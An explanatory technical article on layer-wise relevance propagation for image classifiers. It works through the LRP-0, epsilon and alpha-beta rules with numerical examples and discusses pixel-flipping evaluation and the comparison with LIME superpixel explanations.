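# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the alpha-beta rule: pixel-level relevance compared with superpixel explanations

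## Background: explaining one decision of an image classifier

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single decision of a neural network. It starts from the network's score for one class on one image and passes that score backward through the network until every pixel has a share of it. The alpha-beta rule, one of the oldest of several rules for passing the score backward, treats the inputs that raised a neuron's value separately from those that lowered it. A rival approach works on whole patches of the image instead of pixels. Its best-known example, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), hides patches at random and records how the classifier's output changes.

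### What the network computes

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for a colour one. A feed-forward network turns this list into class scores through a series of layers, with no loops back. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function $g$ to the total. If $a_i$ is the activation, or output value, of neuron $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, then

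$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = g(z_j).$$

The product $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and every LRP rule starts from it. The most common choice for $g$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a neuron receives the values 2 and 1 through weights of 1 and −1, and has a bias of 0.5. The contributions are 2 and −1, so the total with the bias is 1.5, which the neuron outputs unchanged. If the second weight were −3, the total would be −0.5 and the neuron would output zero.

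Image classifiers also use convolutional and pooling layers. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small window of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every window position, so the layer works like a set of small pattern detectors that slide across the image. A pooling layer shrinks the result by replacing each small block of values with its sum, average or maximum. The equations above cover convolution and sum pooling, which are weighted sums, but max pooling needs its own rule because taking a maximum is not a weighted sum.

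The last layer outputs a score for each class. A final step, softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the score before softmax as the quantity to explain, as does LRP. One reason to prefer the score is that the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" fell, even though the image contains no stronger evidence for a cat. LIME, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains the probability, so it differs from LRP in the quantity it explains as well as in its method.

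### The question of attribution

A score shows how strongly the network favours a class, but not why. Attribution is the problem of dividing that score among the parts of the input image to show which parts raised it, which lowered it, and by how much.

Explaining one decision means finding what led the classifier to its answer for a particular image, which may differ from what usually distinguishes the class. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a bicycle. Wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles from other things on average, but they cannot explain why the network answered "bicycle" for a photograph where both are hidden. Some other part of the frame, or the presence of a cyclist, must have led to that answer.

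A classifier's accuracy does not show which parts of an image it relies on. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a comparison of two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well. Heatmaps showed that the deep network based its decision on the horse's contour, while the other classifier, an older design, relied mostly on a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures. Without the tag, the older classifier's accuracy would have dropped considerably, but no test on images from the same collection would have revealed this.

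The copyright tag also shows why an explanation should not be penalized for missing the object. An explanation describes what the classifier used, which may be background, context or even the absence of something. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3, where the missing strokes on the left are strong evidence against an 8. A mask covering only the digit would leave out this evidence.

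### Two ways to answer it

Propagation methods use the network's internals. An ordinary forward pass computes the score, then the algorithm goes back through the layers once and uses the stored activations and weights to divide the score. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a short description from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute that helped develop the method, adds that this works for any class the network knows, including those it did not predict. For instance, one can ask which parts of a picture of a 4 count for and against classifying it as a 9.

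Perturbation methods alter the input, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. They don't use the classifier's internals, so they work on any classifier that accepts an image and returns a number, including one whose owner keeps the weights secret. However, they require many runs. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image network from Google. The explanation also depends on what the analyst puts in place of the hidden parts of the image.

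LRP assigns each pixel a share of the class score, called its relevance, which can be positive or negative. A heatmap of the same size as the image shows these values as colours, often red for positive and blue for negative.

LIME first uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It treats each superpixel as a single unit and gives it one signed weight. The usual display shows the superpixels with positive weight and greys out the rest of the image.

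### What the 2015 paper set out to do

LRP comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Their aim was to write the classifier's output $f(x)$ for an image $x$ as a sum with one term per pixel:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d.$$

A positive $R_d$ means that pixel $d$ is evidence for the class, and a negative $R_d$ means that it is evidence against. The method assumes that the classifier's output is positive when the class is present and negative when it is absent, so zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. The values $R_d$ then explain how far the output for the image is from zero, and in which direction.

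Layer-wise relevance propagation was meant to work on a finished classifier without retraining it, without pixel-level labels, and without first segmenting the image into objects or patches. The demonstration used a downloaded, ready-made network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories.

Bach and colleagues designed their method for both neural networks and bag-of-words models, which many image classifiers still were in 2015. A bag-of-words model describes many small regions of an image by their texture or colour, compares each description with a fixed vocabulary of typical ones ("visual words"), and pools the results into a single list for the whole image. It then scores that list with a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. The horse classifier that relied on the copyright tag was of this general type. Both kinds of model compute their answer in stages, which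 was all Bach and colleagues needed to pass the score back stage by stage.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is defined by constraints, chiefly that total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer. The original paper proposed several rules that meet these constraints exactly or approximately. Because LRP allows more than one rule, much of the later literature is about which rule to choose.

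### Sensitivity and contribution

Before LRP, a common way to make a heatmap was to compute the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed a little. Montavon and colleagues define a pixel's sensitivity score as the square of that rate of change. Sensitivity is quick and easy to compute, but it differs from a decomposition of the score. In their example of a car-detecting network, sensitivity shows what would make the image more or less a car, whereas a decomposition shows what makes it a car.

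A linear classifier with three input pixels shows the difference between the two. Let $f(x) = 4x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$. The image $x = (0, 6, 1)$ then has a score of 4.

| Pixel | Value | Rate of change | Sensitivity (squared) | Contribution (value × weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

The contributions add up to the score, 4. The sensitivities add up to 21, the squared length of the gradient, which has no particular relation to the score. Sensitivity also ranks the pixels differently. It puts $x_1$ first, even though that pixel is zero and adds nothing to the score. The pixel that provides all of the positive evidence, $x_2$, comes last.

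In a network with curved responses, the gap between an input's gradient and its contribution to the output can be wider still. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The single input is responsible for the whole output of about 0.993, but the gradient is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. Bach and colleagues raise a related objection, that the gradient at a given image need not point toward the boundary where the decision would change. It can point toward a nearby peak or dip in the score on the same side of the boundary.

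Measuring a pixel's contribution implicitly assumes that zero means "absent". A pixel with value zero contributes nothing whatever its weight, so the explanation depends on how black and white are encoded. In one set of experiments on handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues rescaled the pixels to run from −1 (white) to 1 (black) so that blank areas could also count as evidence. The open top of a 4 then received positive relevance for "4" and negative relevance for "9".

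### Pixel flipping and its weakness

Nobody knows the true relevance of each pixel in a photograph, so researchers need an indirect test of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the output depends on. Bach and colleagues proposed pixel flipping. The tester ranks the pixels by relevance, alters the highest-ranked first, runs the network again after each step and plots the class score. If the ranking is good, the score should fall fast. On their digit images, they altered each pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which turns black into white and white into black.

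Colour photographs have no such natural opposite. Samek and colleagues therefore generalised the test to regions, replacing blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. They altered 100 blocks per image, 15.7% of its area, and summarised the curve as the average drop over all steps,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ alterations, $L$ is the number of alterations and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. AOPC is short for "area over the perturbation curve", and higher is better. Other authors report the area under the curve, where lower is better. The basic idea has lasted: *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still defines pixel flipping as the drop in the class score when pixels disappear in decreasing order of attribution.

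The three-pixel classifier shows the appeal of the test, but also that the result can depend on the replacement value. If altering a pixel means setting it to zero, the order by contribution ($x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$) takes the score from 4 to −2 at the first step. The order by sensitivity ($x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$) leaves it at 4 and then raises it to 6. The contribution order does much better, but the test favors it because both the contributions and the test use zero to represent absence. If the replacement value is 3 instead, altering $x_2$ alone lowers the score by 3, while altering $x_3$ alone lowers it by 4, so the most damaging pixel to alter is now the one with a negative contribution.

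A worse problem with real networks is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. Noise squares or black dots may disrupt a network regardless of what information they cover. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that when the score drops, it is unclear whether the test removed information or introduced artefacts. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random-noise case to a comparison on ImageNet photographs, and found that how fast the score drops depends on how isolated the altered pixels are, as well as on the information they held. This affects comparisons of pixel heatmaps with superpixels, since top-ranked pixels may be scattered over the image while a superpixel is removed as one solid block.

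Even the researchers who developed the test have given different advice on what a fair alteration would be. Samek and colleagues deliberately chose random values because they considered a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Two years later, Montavon and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the earlier paper, advised keeping the altered image as close to real data as possible so that the network works reliably throughout the test. The second approach seems safer but is hard to carry out. Bach and colleagues had already remarked that a grey box may hide a flower well but would hardly hide a grey road.

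One remedy is to retrain. The 2018 benchmark removes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains new networks on what is left and measures their accuracy. The training images then match the altered test images, but the new networks are not the network whose decision needed explaining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the accuracy they can reach also depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered images, and so partly on the data. Another remedy is to replace the removed pixels with something more natural. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) names two options, which are pixels from a matching source image, where one exists, and inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap.

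Many studies still use the simple version and try to reduce its problems. *MambaLIFT* (2026) tests explanations for a recent type of vision network on 1,000 images. It sets the image's mean colour as the main replacement in advance, uses the same replacement for every method it compares, and then repeats the whole test with blurred pixels.

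## How relevance is passed from the output back to the pixels

LRP starts after an ordinary forward pass, with the activation of every neuron still in memory. The analyst picks a class and sets the relevance of its output neuron to the class score before softmax, and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. For a misclassified image, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* starting from the correct class, to show where the network found evidence for it.

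### Messages from one layer to the next

The algorithm then moves down one layer at a time. It splits the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron $j$ into messages, one for each input of that neuron. The message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the amount that goes from neuron $j$ to input $i$. Most neurons feed several neurons in the layer above, so they receive several messages on the way back. A neuron's own relevance is the sum of these messages:

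$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The algorithm can now split $R_i$ in the same way, and it stops when it reaches the numbers that encode the pixels.

Bach and colleagues require the messages leaving a neuron to add up to that neuron's relevance, $\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j$. Conservation for the whole layer follows from changing the order of summation:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_j \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_j R_j.$$

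The total is therefore the same in every layer, and the relevances of the inputs add up to the class score.

The activation function $g$ affects how much relevance neuron $j$ holds, but for a given $R_j$ the messages depend only on what the neuron received from the layer below. Bach and colleagues point out that the procedure therefore works even for activation functions with jumps, where no gradient exists.

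### Conservation does not settle the answer

Many ways of splitting relevance satisfy these equations, and some of them make poor explanations. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier. Let $z_d$ be the contribution of input $d$, leave out the bias, and divide the score by the size of each contribution without regard to its sign:

$$R_d = f(x)\,\frac{|z_d|}{\sum_{d'} |z_{d'}|}.$$

The fractions add up to 1, so this rule conserves relevance exactly. In the three-pixel classifier from the previous section, the contributions were 0, 6 and −2 and the score was 4. The rule gives the pixels relevances of 0, 3 and 1, which add up to 4, but the third pixel counts as evidence for the class even though it lowered the score by 2. Under this rule, no pixel can count against the class when the score is positive. Using the contributions themselves (0, 6 and −2) as relevances also conserves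 the total and gets the signs right.

Bach and colleagues mention that one could also require larger positive contributions to receive messages at least as large as those of smaller ones when a neuron's total and relevance are both positive. The faulty rule meets this constraint too, because the constraint does not cover negative contributions, so the propagation rule itself has to determine the signs of the messages.

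### The basic rule

LRP-0 divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j.$$

If the bias $b_j$ is zero, the messages from neuron $j$ add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j = R_j,$$

so LRP-0 meets the condition for conservation. An inactive ReLU neuron causes no trouble. Its output is zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above, receives no relevance and has none to pass on.

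A network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is small enough to work through by hand. For the input $x = (1, 2, 1)$,

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3) = 2, \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2 + x_3) = 2, \quad f = 2h_1 - h_2 = 2.$$

The output neuron starts with a relevance of 2. The contributions of 4 from $h_1$ and −2 from $h_2$ add up to 2, so the hidden neurons receive relevances of 4 and −2. Each hidden neuron then divides its relevance among the inputs. The contributions to $h_1$ are 1, 2 and −1, which are 0.5, 1 and −0.5 times their sum. The contributions to $h_2$ are −1, 2 and 1, which are −0.5, 1 and 0.5 times their sum.

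| | to $x_1$ | to $x_2$ | to $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from $h_1$ (relevance 4) | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Messages from $h_2$ (relevance −2) | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Relevance of the input | 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |

The message from $h_2$ to $x_1$ is positive because $h_2$ lowers the class score and $x_1$ reduces the activation of $h_2$, so $x_1$ raises the score by this route as well. The second input increases the activation of both hidden neurons. It receives a relevance of 4 through the first and −2 through the second. Its total of 2 is less than the relevance of $x_1$, although its value is twice as large.

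The fractions for one upper neuron form a column of a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the whole backward pass. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) uses this form to define conservation as the requirement that every column sum to 1. Both columns here, (0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1, 0.5), meet this requirement, but with signed contributions the entries can be negative or greater than 1.

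### The same numbers from the gradient

While both hidden neurons are active, the network above is just a linear function:

$$f = 2(x_1 + x_2 - x_3) - (-x_1 + x_2 + x_3) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 3x_3.$$

Its gradient is (3, 1, −3). Multiplying each entry by its input value gives (3, 2, −3), which is the LRP-0 result.

The match holds for any network of this kind, and the proof goes down layer by layer. Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the gradient, $R_j = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$. This is true at the output, where the gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1. An active ReLU neuron outputs its total unchanged, so $a_j = z_j$ and the two cancel:

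$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

Inactive neurons add nothing to either side. The relation therefore holds in the next layer down as well, and eventually at the pixels.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) proved this equivalence. According to *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020), it requires a network with only linear layers, ReLU activations and max pooling. The rule must also include the biases in the denominator and omit any stabilising constant. Many image classifiers of the 2010s meet the condition on layers.

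*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed that LRP-0 and its stabilised version always amount to a modified gradient times the input, with the ratio $g(z)/z$ replacing the slope $g'(z)$ at each neuron. The ratio and slope are equal for a ReLU but generally differ for other activation functions. For the hyperbolic tangent at $z = 2$, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope only 0.07, because the ratio is the average slope between zero and $z$, while the curve has almost flattened out at $z$. The difference can be much larger for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs 0.5 at zero. At $z = 0.01$ its slope is 0.25 but the ratio is about 50. In the paper's tests on networks with such functions, the relevance piled up on a few inputs and the heatmaps became meaningless.

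*Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* concludes that LRP-0 gives a valid decomposition of what a ReLU network computes, since the network acts as a single linear function for a given image. But the equivalence means that on these networks LRP-0 adds nothing to a method that any deep-learning library can run in two lines of code, and that it has the same weaknesses as the gradient.

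### Why LRP-0 becomes noisy

A ReLU network stays linear only as long as the same neurons stay active. When a change in the image switches a neuron on or off, the gradient jumps, even though the score changes continuously. This happens in the small network when $x_1$ rises from 2.9 to 3.1 while the other inputs stay at 2 and 1.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Relevance of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
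|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.9, 2, 1) | 3.9 | 0.1 | 7.7 | 8.7, 2, −3 |
| (3.1, 2, 1) | 4.1 | 0 | 8.2 | 6.2, 4, −2 |

The score rises by only 0.5, but the relevance of $x_2$ doubles even though $x_2$ did not change, and the relevance of $x_1$ falls even though its value went up. $h_2$ causes these changes, although it adds almost nothing to the score in the first row and nothing in the second. Its relevance in the first row is only −0.1, but the messages it passes down are 2.9, −2 and −1.

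A deep network has a vast number of neurons near such a switching point, and their jumps add up through the layers. As a result, neighbouring pixels, or nearly identical images, get gradients that seem unrelated, an effect researchers call shattered gradients. Samek, Arras and colleagues attribute the noisy look of LRP-0 heatmaps of deep networks to this effect, and they would reserve the rule for simple functions such as the top few layers. They also say that LRP-0 explanations closely follow the function and its gradient, so the noise reflects the network's real response to very small changes. Such a heatmap is of little use to someone who wants to know which parts of the picture mattered.

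### Small denominators and the epsilon rule

The problem with $h_2$ arose because its contributions nearly cancel. A neuron with contributions of 3, 1 and −3.9 has a total of 0.1. If its relevance is 1, LRP-0 divides each contribution by 0.1 and produces messages of 30, 10 and −39. These add up to 1, so relevance is conserved, but each message is at least ten times the neuron's relevance in magnitude. As the total approaches zero, the messages grow without limit.

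Ancona and colleagues explain why such an explosion is less of a danger in a pure ReLU network, where the ratio $g(z)/z$ stays bounded as $z$ approaches zero. A neuron with a tiny total therefore also has a tiny output and normally little relevance. With LRP-0 in every layer, a neuron with a total of 0.1 can have a relevance of 1 only if the gradient at that neuron is 10. This no longer holds if the network uses sigmoids or if the layers above use a different rule, because a neuron's relevance is then not tied to its total.

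The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by adding a small positive constant $\varepsilon$ with the sign of the total:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,$$

where the sign of zero counts as positive. Without a bias, the messages now add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{|z_j|}{|z_j| + \varepsilon}\,R_j,$$

so the constant absorbs a fraction $\varepsilon/(|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ of the neuron's relevance. For the neuron with the total of 0.1, the loss depends heavily on the choice of $\varepsilon$:

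| $\varepsilon$ | Messages | Relevance passed on | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 10, −39 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 27.3, 9.1, −35.5 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 15, 5, −19.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7, 0.9, −3.5 | 0.09 | 91% |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the messages from $h_2$ at the input (2.9, 2, 1) would shrink by half, while a neuron with a total of 10 would lose only 1% of its relevance. The rule therefore mostly suppresses neurons whose inputs are weak or cancel one another out, the same neurons that caused the jumps in the small network.

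The constant began as a numerical safeguard, but larger values also filter out noise. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) used pixel flipping to compare values of 0.01, 1 and 100 on 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs. A value of 1 did best on both collections. The order of the other two depended on how the researchers handled the network's normalisation layers. A constant of 100 did not always come last, even though it can absorb nearly all the relevance, because pixel flipping uses only the ranking of the pixels and so does not penalise a heatmap for losing most of its total relevance.

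There is no principled way to set the constant. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, call its value somewhat arbitrary and warn that it can dampen the explanation or add noise. They avoid it by computing LRP-0 as gradient times input, which involves no division. The constant also has the same units as $z_j$, so a value that has little effect in a layer with large totals may have a large effect in one with smaller totals. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, redefine relevance so that conservation holds only up to a multiplying factor, which removes nearly all divisions by small numbers. The alpha-beta rule, the other solution in the 2015 paper, separates positive and negative contributions so that they cannot cancel in a denominator.

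### Where the bias's share goes

Real networks have biases, and under LRP-0 each bias takes a share of the relevance. The messages from neuron $j$ then add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

In the previous section's example, a neuron has contributions of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If its relevance is also 1.5, it sends messages of 2 and −1 to its inputs, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the bias. If the bias were −0.5 instead, the total and the relevance would both be 0.5, but the messages would still be 2 and −1. These sum to 1, so more relevance would leave the neuron than entered it.

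One can treat the bias as an extra input that always has the value 1 and whose relevance never reaches a pixel. The total relevance is then conserved, but the pixel relevances alone no longer add up to the score. Arras and colleagues recommend setting all biases to zero when checking new code, since only then should the pixel relevances sum exactly to the score.

Bach and colleagues also allow the leftover relevance to go back to the inputs. If the two inputs in the example share the 0.5 equally, they get 2.25 and −0.75, and the total is again 1.5. However, an input then gets some relevance merely for being connected to the neuron, even if its value or weight is zero. Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that some LRP rules give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output, and this is one way that can happen.

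### Convolution, pooling and batch normalisation

Convolution is a weighted sum, so it needs no new rule. Only the number of messages each input receives is different. If a layer slides 3 by 3 windows across the image one pixel at a time, each pixel away from the border lies in nine windows. If the layer has 64 detectors, the pixel receives 9 × 64 = 576 messages for each colour channel, and its relevance is their sum.

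In average pooling, LRP-0 divides the relevance in proportion to the activations in the block. For max pooling, the usual rule is winner-take-all, which gives all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation. Bach and colleagues derive this rule as the limit of a generalised mean, which raises the activations to a power $p$ before averaging them. Neuron $i$ then receives a share of $a_i^p / \sum_{i'} a_{i'}^p$. In a block with activations 4, 3, 1 and 0, the largest gets 50% of the relevance at $p = 1$ and about 95% at $p = 10$. As $p$ grows, the generalised mean approaches the maximum and this share approaches 100%. The gradient also follows only the largest activation, so max pooling does not disturb the equivalence. However, winner-take-all can exaggerate the importance of the largest activation. Without the 4, the pooled value in this block would fall only to 3, yet the neuron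 with activation 3 receives no relevance.

Batch normalisation is a layer that shifts and rescales each neuron's total to keep training stable. After training, its constants are fixed. If $m$ and $v$ are the stored mean and variance, $\delta$ a small constant, and $c$ and $d$ the learned scale and shift, it computes

$$y = c\,\frac{z - m}{\sqrt{v + \delta}} + d.$$

This is a linear function, so one can merge it into the convolutional or fully connected layer before it, as *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) sets out. The merged layer has the weights and bias

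$$w' = \frac{c}{\sqrt{v + \delta}}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{c}{\sqrt{v + \delta}}\,(b - m) + d.$$

The new network gives the same output as the original for every image, and LRP then runs on it with no separate normalisation layer to handle. In some architectures, a ReLU sits between the normalisation and the next linear layer. The 2022 paper swaps the normalisation and the ReLU, which requires a ReLU with a cut-off other than zero, and then merges the normalisation into the linear layer. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also merges the normalisation layer with the nearest convolutional or fully connected layer.

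A simpler option is to pass relevance through the normalisation layer unchanged, as *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) does. The two treatments can give different heatmaps for the same network. For example, a neuron might have contributions of 2 and −1 and no bias, followed by a normalisation with mean 0.5, variance 0.25, scale 1 and no shift. The neuron's total and the normalised output are then both 1. If a relevance of 1 passes through unchanged, the inputs receive 2 and −1. If the normalisation is instead merged into the neuron, the weights double and a bias of −1 appears, so the inputs receive 4 and −2 and the bias receives −1. Passing relevance through unchanged keeps the inputs' total at 1 but loses the match with gradient times input that merging preserves.

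Skip connections and attention layers, which combine signals in other ways, need rules of their own.

### From colour channels to a heatmap

For a colour photograph, the backward pass ends with three relevances per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Adding them gives one value per pixel and leaves the total relevance unchanged. If a pixel's channels have relevances of 3, −2 and 0.5, the heatmap shows 1.5, and the viewer cannot see that the channels had relevances of opposite sign.

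Gradient maps usually combine the colour channels differently. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the common choice of taking the largest absolute value, while Sixt and colleagues describe summing the absolute values. With the same three numbers, these methods would give 3 and 5.5. Both lose the sign, so comparing an LRP heatmap with a gradient map also means comparing two ways of combining the channels.

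### What it costs

An explanation takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has. The forward pass does not depend on the class, so explaining a second class for the same image takes only another backward pass. A forward pass through VGG-16, a widely used image network with 138 million weights, takes about 15.5 billion elementary operations. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that fast implementations on graphics processors can produce hundreds of explanations per second.

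Other remedies for noisy gradients take more computation. A common one averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image, with a backward pass for each copy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes LRP as building the smoothing into its propagation rules, so it needs only one backward pass.

LRP can also take little code to implement. Arras and colleagues rewrite each activation $g(z)$ as $z$ times the ratio $g(z)/z$ and have the software treat the ratio as a constant. The output stays the same, but the library's ordinary gradient, multiplied by the input, now equals the LRP result. They tested this on two language models with a variant of LRP made for attention layers, and it ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that computes the relevances explicitly at every layer.

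## How the alpha-beta rule weighs positive and negative evidence

LRP-0 divides by the difference between a neuron's positive and negative contributions, so it goes wrong when they nearly cancel and that difference is small. The alpha-beta rule avoids this by separating the contributions by sign, dividing each group by its own total, and giving the two groups fixed weights.

### The formula and its two sign conventions

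For a neuron $j$, let $P_j$ be the sum of its positive contributions and $N_j$ the sum of its negative ones without the minus sign. A bias counts toward the group that matches its sign, so $z_j = P_j - N_j$. The rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{P_j} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{N_j}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \ge 0,$$

where $z_{ij}^+ = \max(z_{ij}, 0)$ and $z_{ij}^- = \max(-z_{ij}, 0)$. A contribution cannot be both positive and negative, so at most one of the two fractions matters for any input. Without a bias, the fractions within each group add up to 1. The positive group then receives $\alpha R_j$ in total and the negative group $-\beta R_j$, which together make $R_j$.

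The ratio of the negative contributions' share to the positive contributions' share is therefore $\beta/\alpha = \beta/(1+\beta)$ for every image. Under alpha2-beta1, a neuron with positive relevance sends out half as much negative relevance as positive, and under alpha1-beta0 it sends out no negative relevance. As $\beta$ increases, the ratio approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Papers write the rule in two ways. Bach and colleagues (2015) put a plus sign between the two fractions and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), Samek, Montavon and colleagues used a minus sign and required $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Only the sign of $\beta$ differs, so $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ in the older form is now called alpha2-beta1. Nyiri and Gibaru still used the older form in 2025, so it is worth checking which form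 a paper uses before copying its settings.

The older form also allows values that defeat the rule's purpose. Bach and colleagues use $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ as an example in working out conservation. The neuron from the discussion of small denominators has contributions of 3, 1 and −3.9 and a relevance of 1, so these weights give messages of 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. The input with the negative contribution gets the largest positive share, which is the same fault as dividing by absolute size. The condition $\beta \ge 0$ in the later convention rules this out.

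With the usual settings, the same neuron shows what the rule was designed to achieve:

| Rule | Message to 3 | Message to 1 | Message to −3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 30 | 10 | −39 |
| alpha2-beta1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| alpha1-beta0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

No fraction within a group can exceed 1, so no message can exceed $\alpha$ times the neuron's relevance in size.

Like LRP-0, the alpha-beta rule assigns part of the relevance to the bias. The neuron in the earlier example has input contributions of 2 and −1, a bias of 0.5 and a relevance of 1.5. Alpha2-beta1 assigns 2.4 and −1.5 to the inputs and 0.6 to the bias, whereas LRP-0 assigned 2 and −1 to the inputs and 0.5 to the bias.

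### LRP-0 as the same rule with weights that vary

LRP-0 also fits the alpha-beta formula, provided that each neuron gets its own weights. For an input with a positive contribution, the LRP-0 fraction is

$$\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{P_j - N_j} = \frac{P_j}{P_j - N_j}\cdot\frac{z_{ij}^+}{P_j},$$

and for an input with a negative contribution it is

$$\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} = -\frac{z_{ij}^-}{P_j - N_j} = -\frac{N_j}{P_j - N_j}\cdot\frac{z_{ij}^-}{N_j}.$$

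LRP-0 is therefore an alpha-beta rule with $\alpha_j = P_j/(P_j - N_j)$ and $\beta_j = N_j/(P_j - N_j)$. These weights differ by 1, as the rule requires, and $\beta_j/\alpha_j$ equals $N_j/P_j$, the neuron's ratio of negative to positive input.

| $P_j$ | $N_j$ | $\alpha_j$ under LRP-0 | $\beta_j$ under LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 40 | 39 |

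Alpha2-beta1 matches LRP-0 only for neurons whose negative input is half as large as their positive input. If the two nearly cancel, as in the last row, the fixed weights keep the messages small. If the negative input is tiny, as in the first row, the fixed weights exaggerate it. LRP-0 passes on about 1% of the neuron's relevance as negative messages, while alpha2-beta1 passes on 100%. Alpha1-beta0 matches LRP-0 only when the neuron has no negative input.

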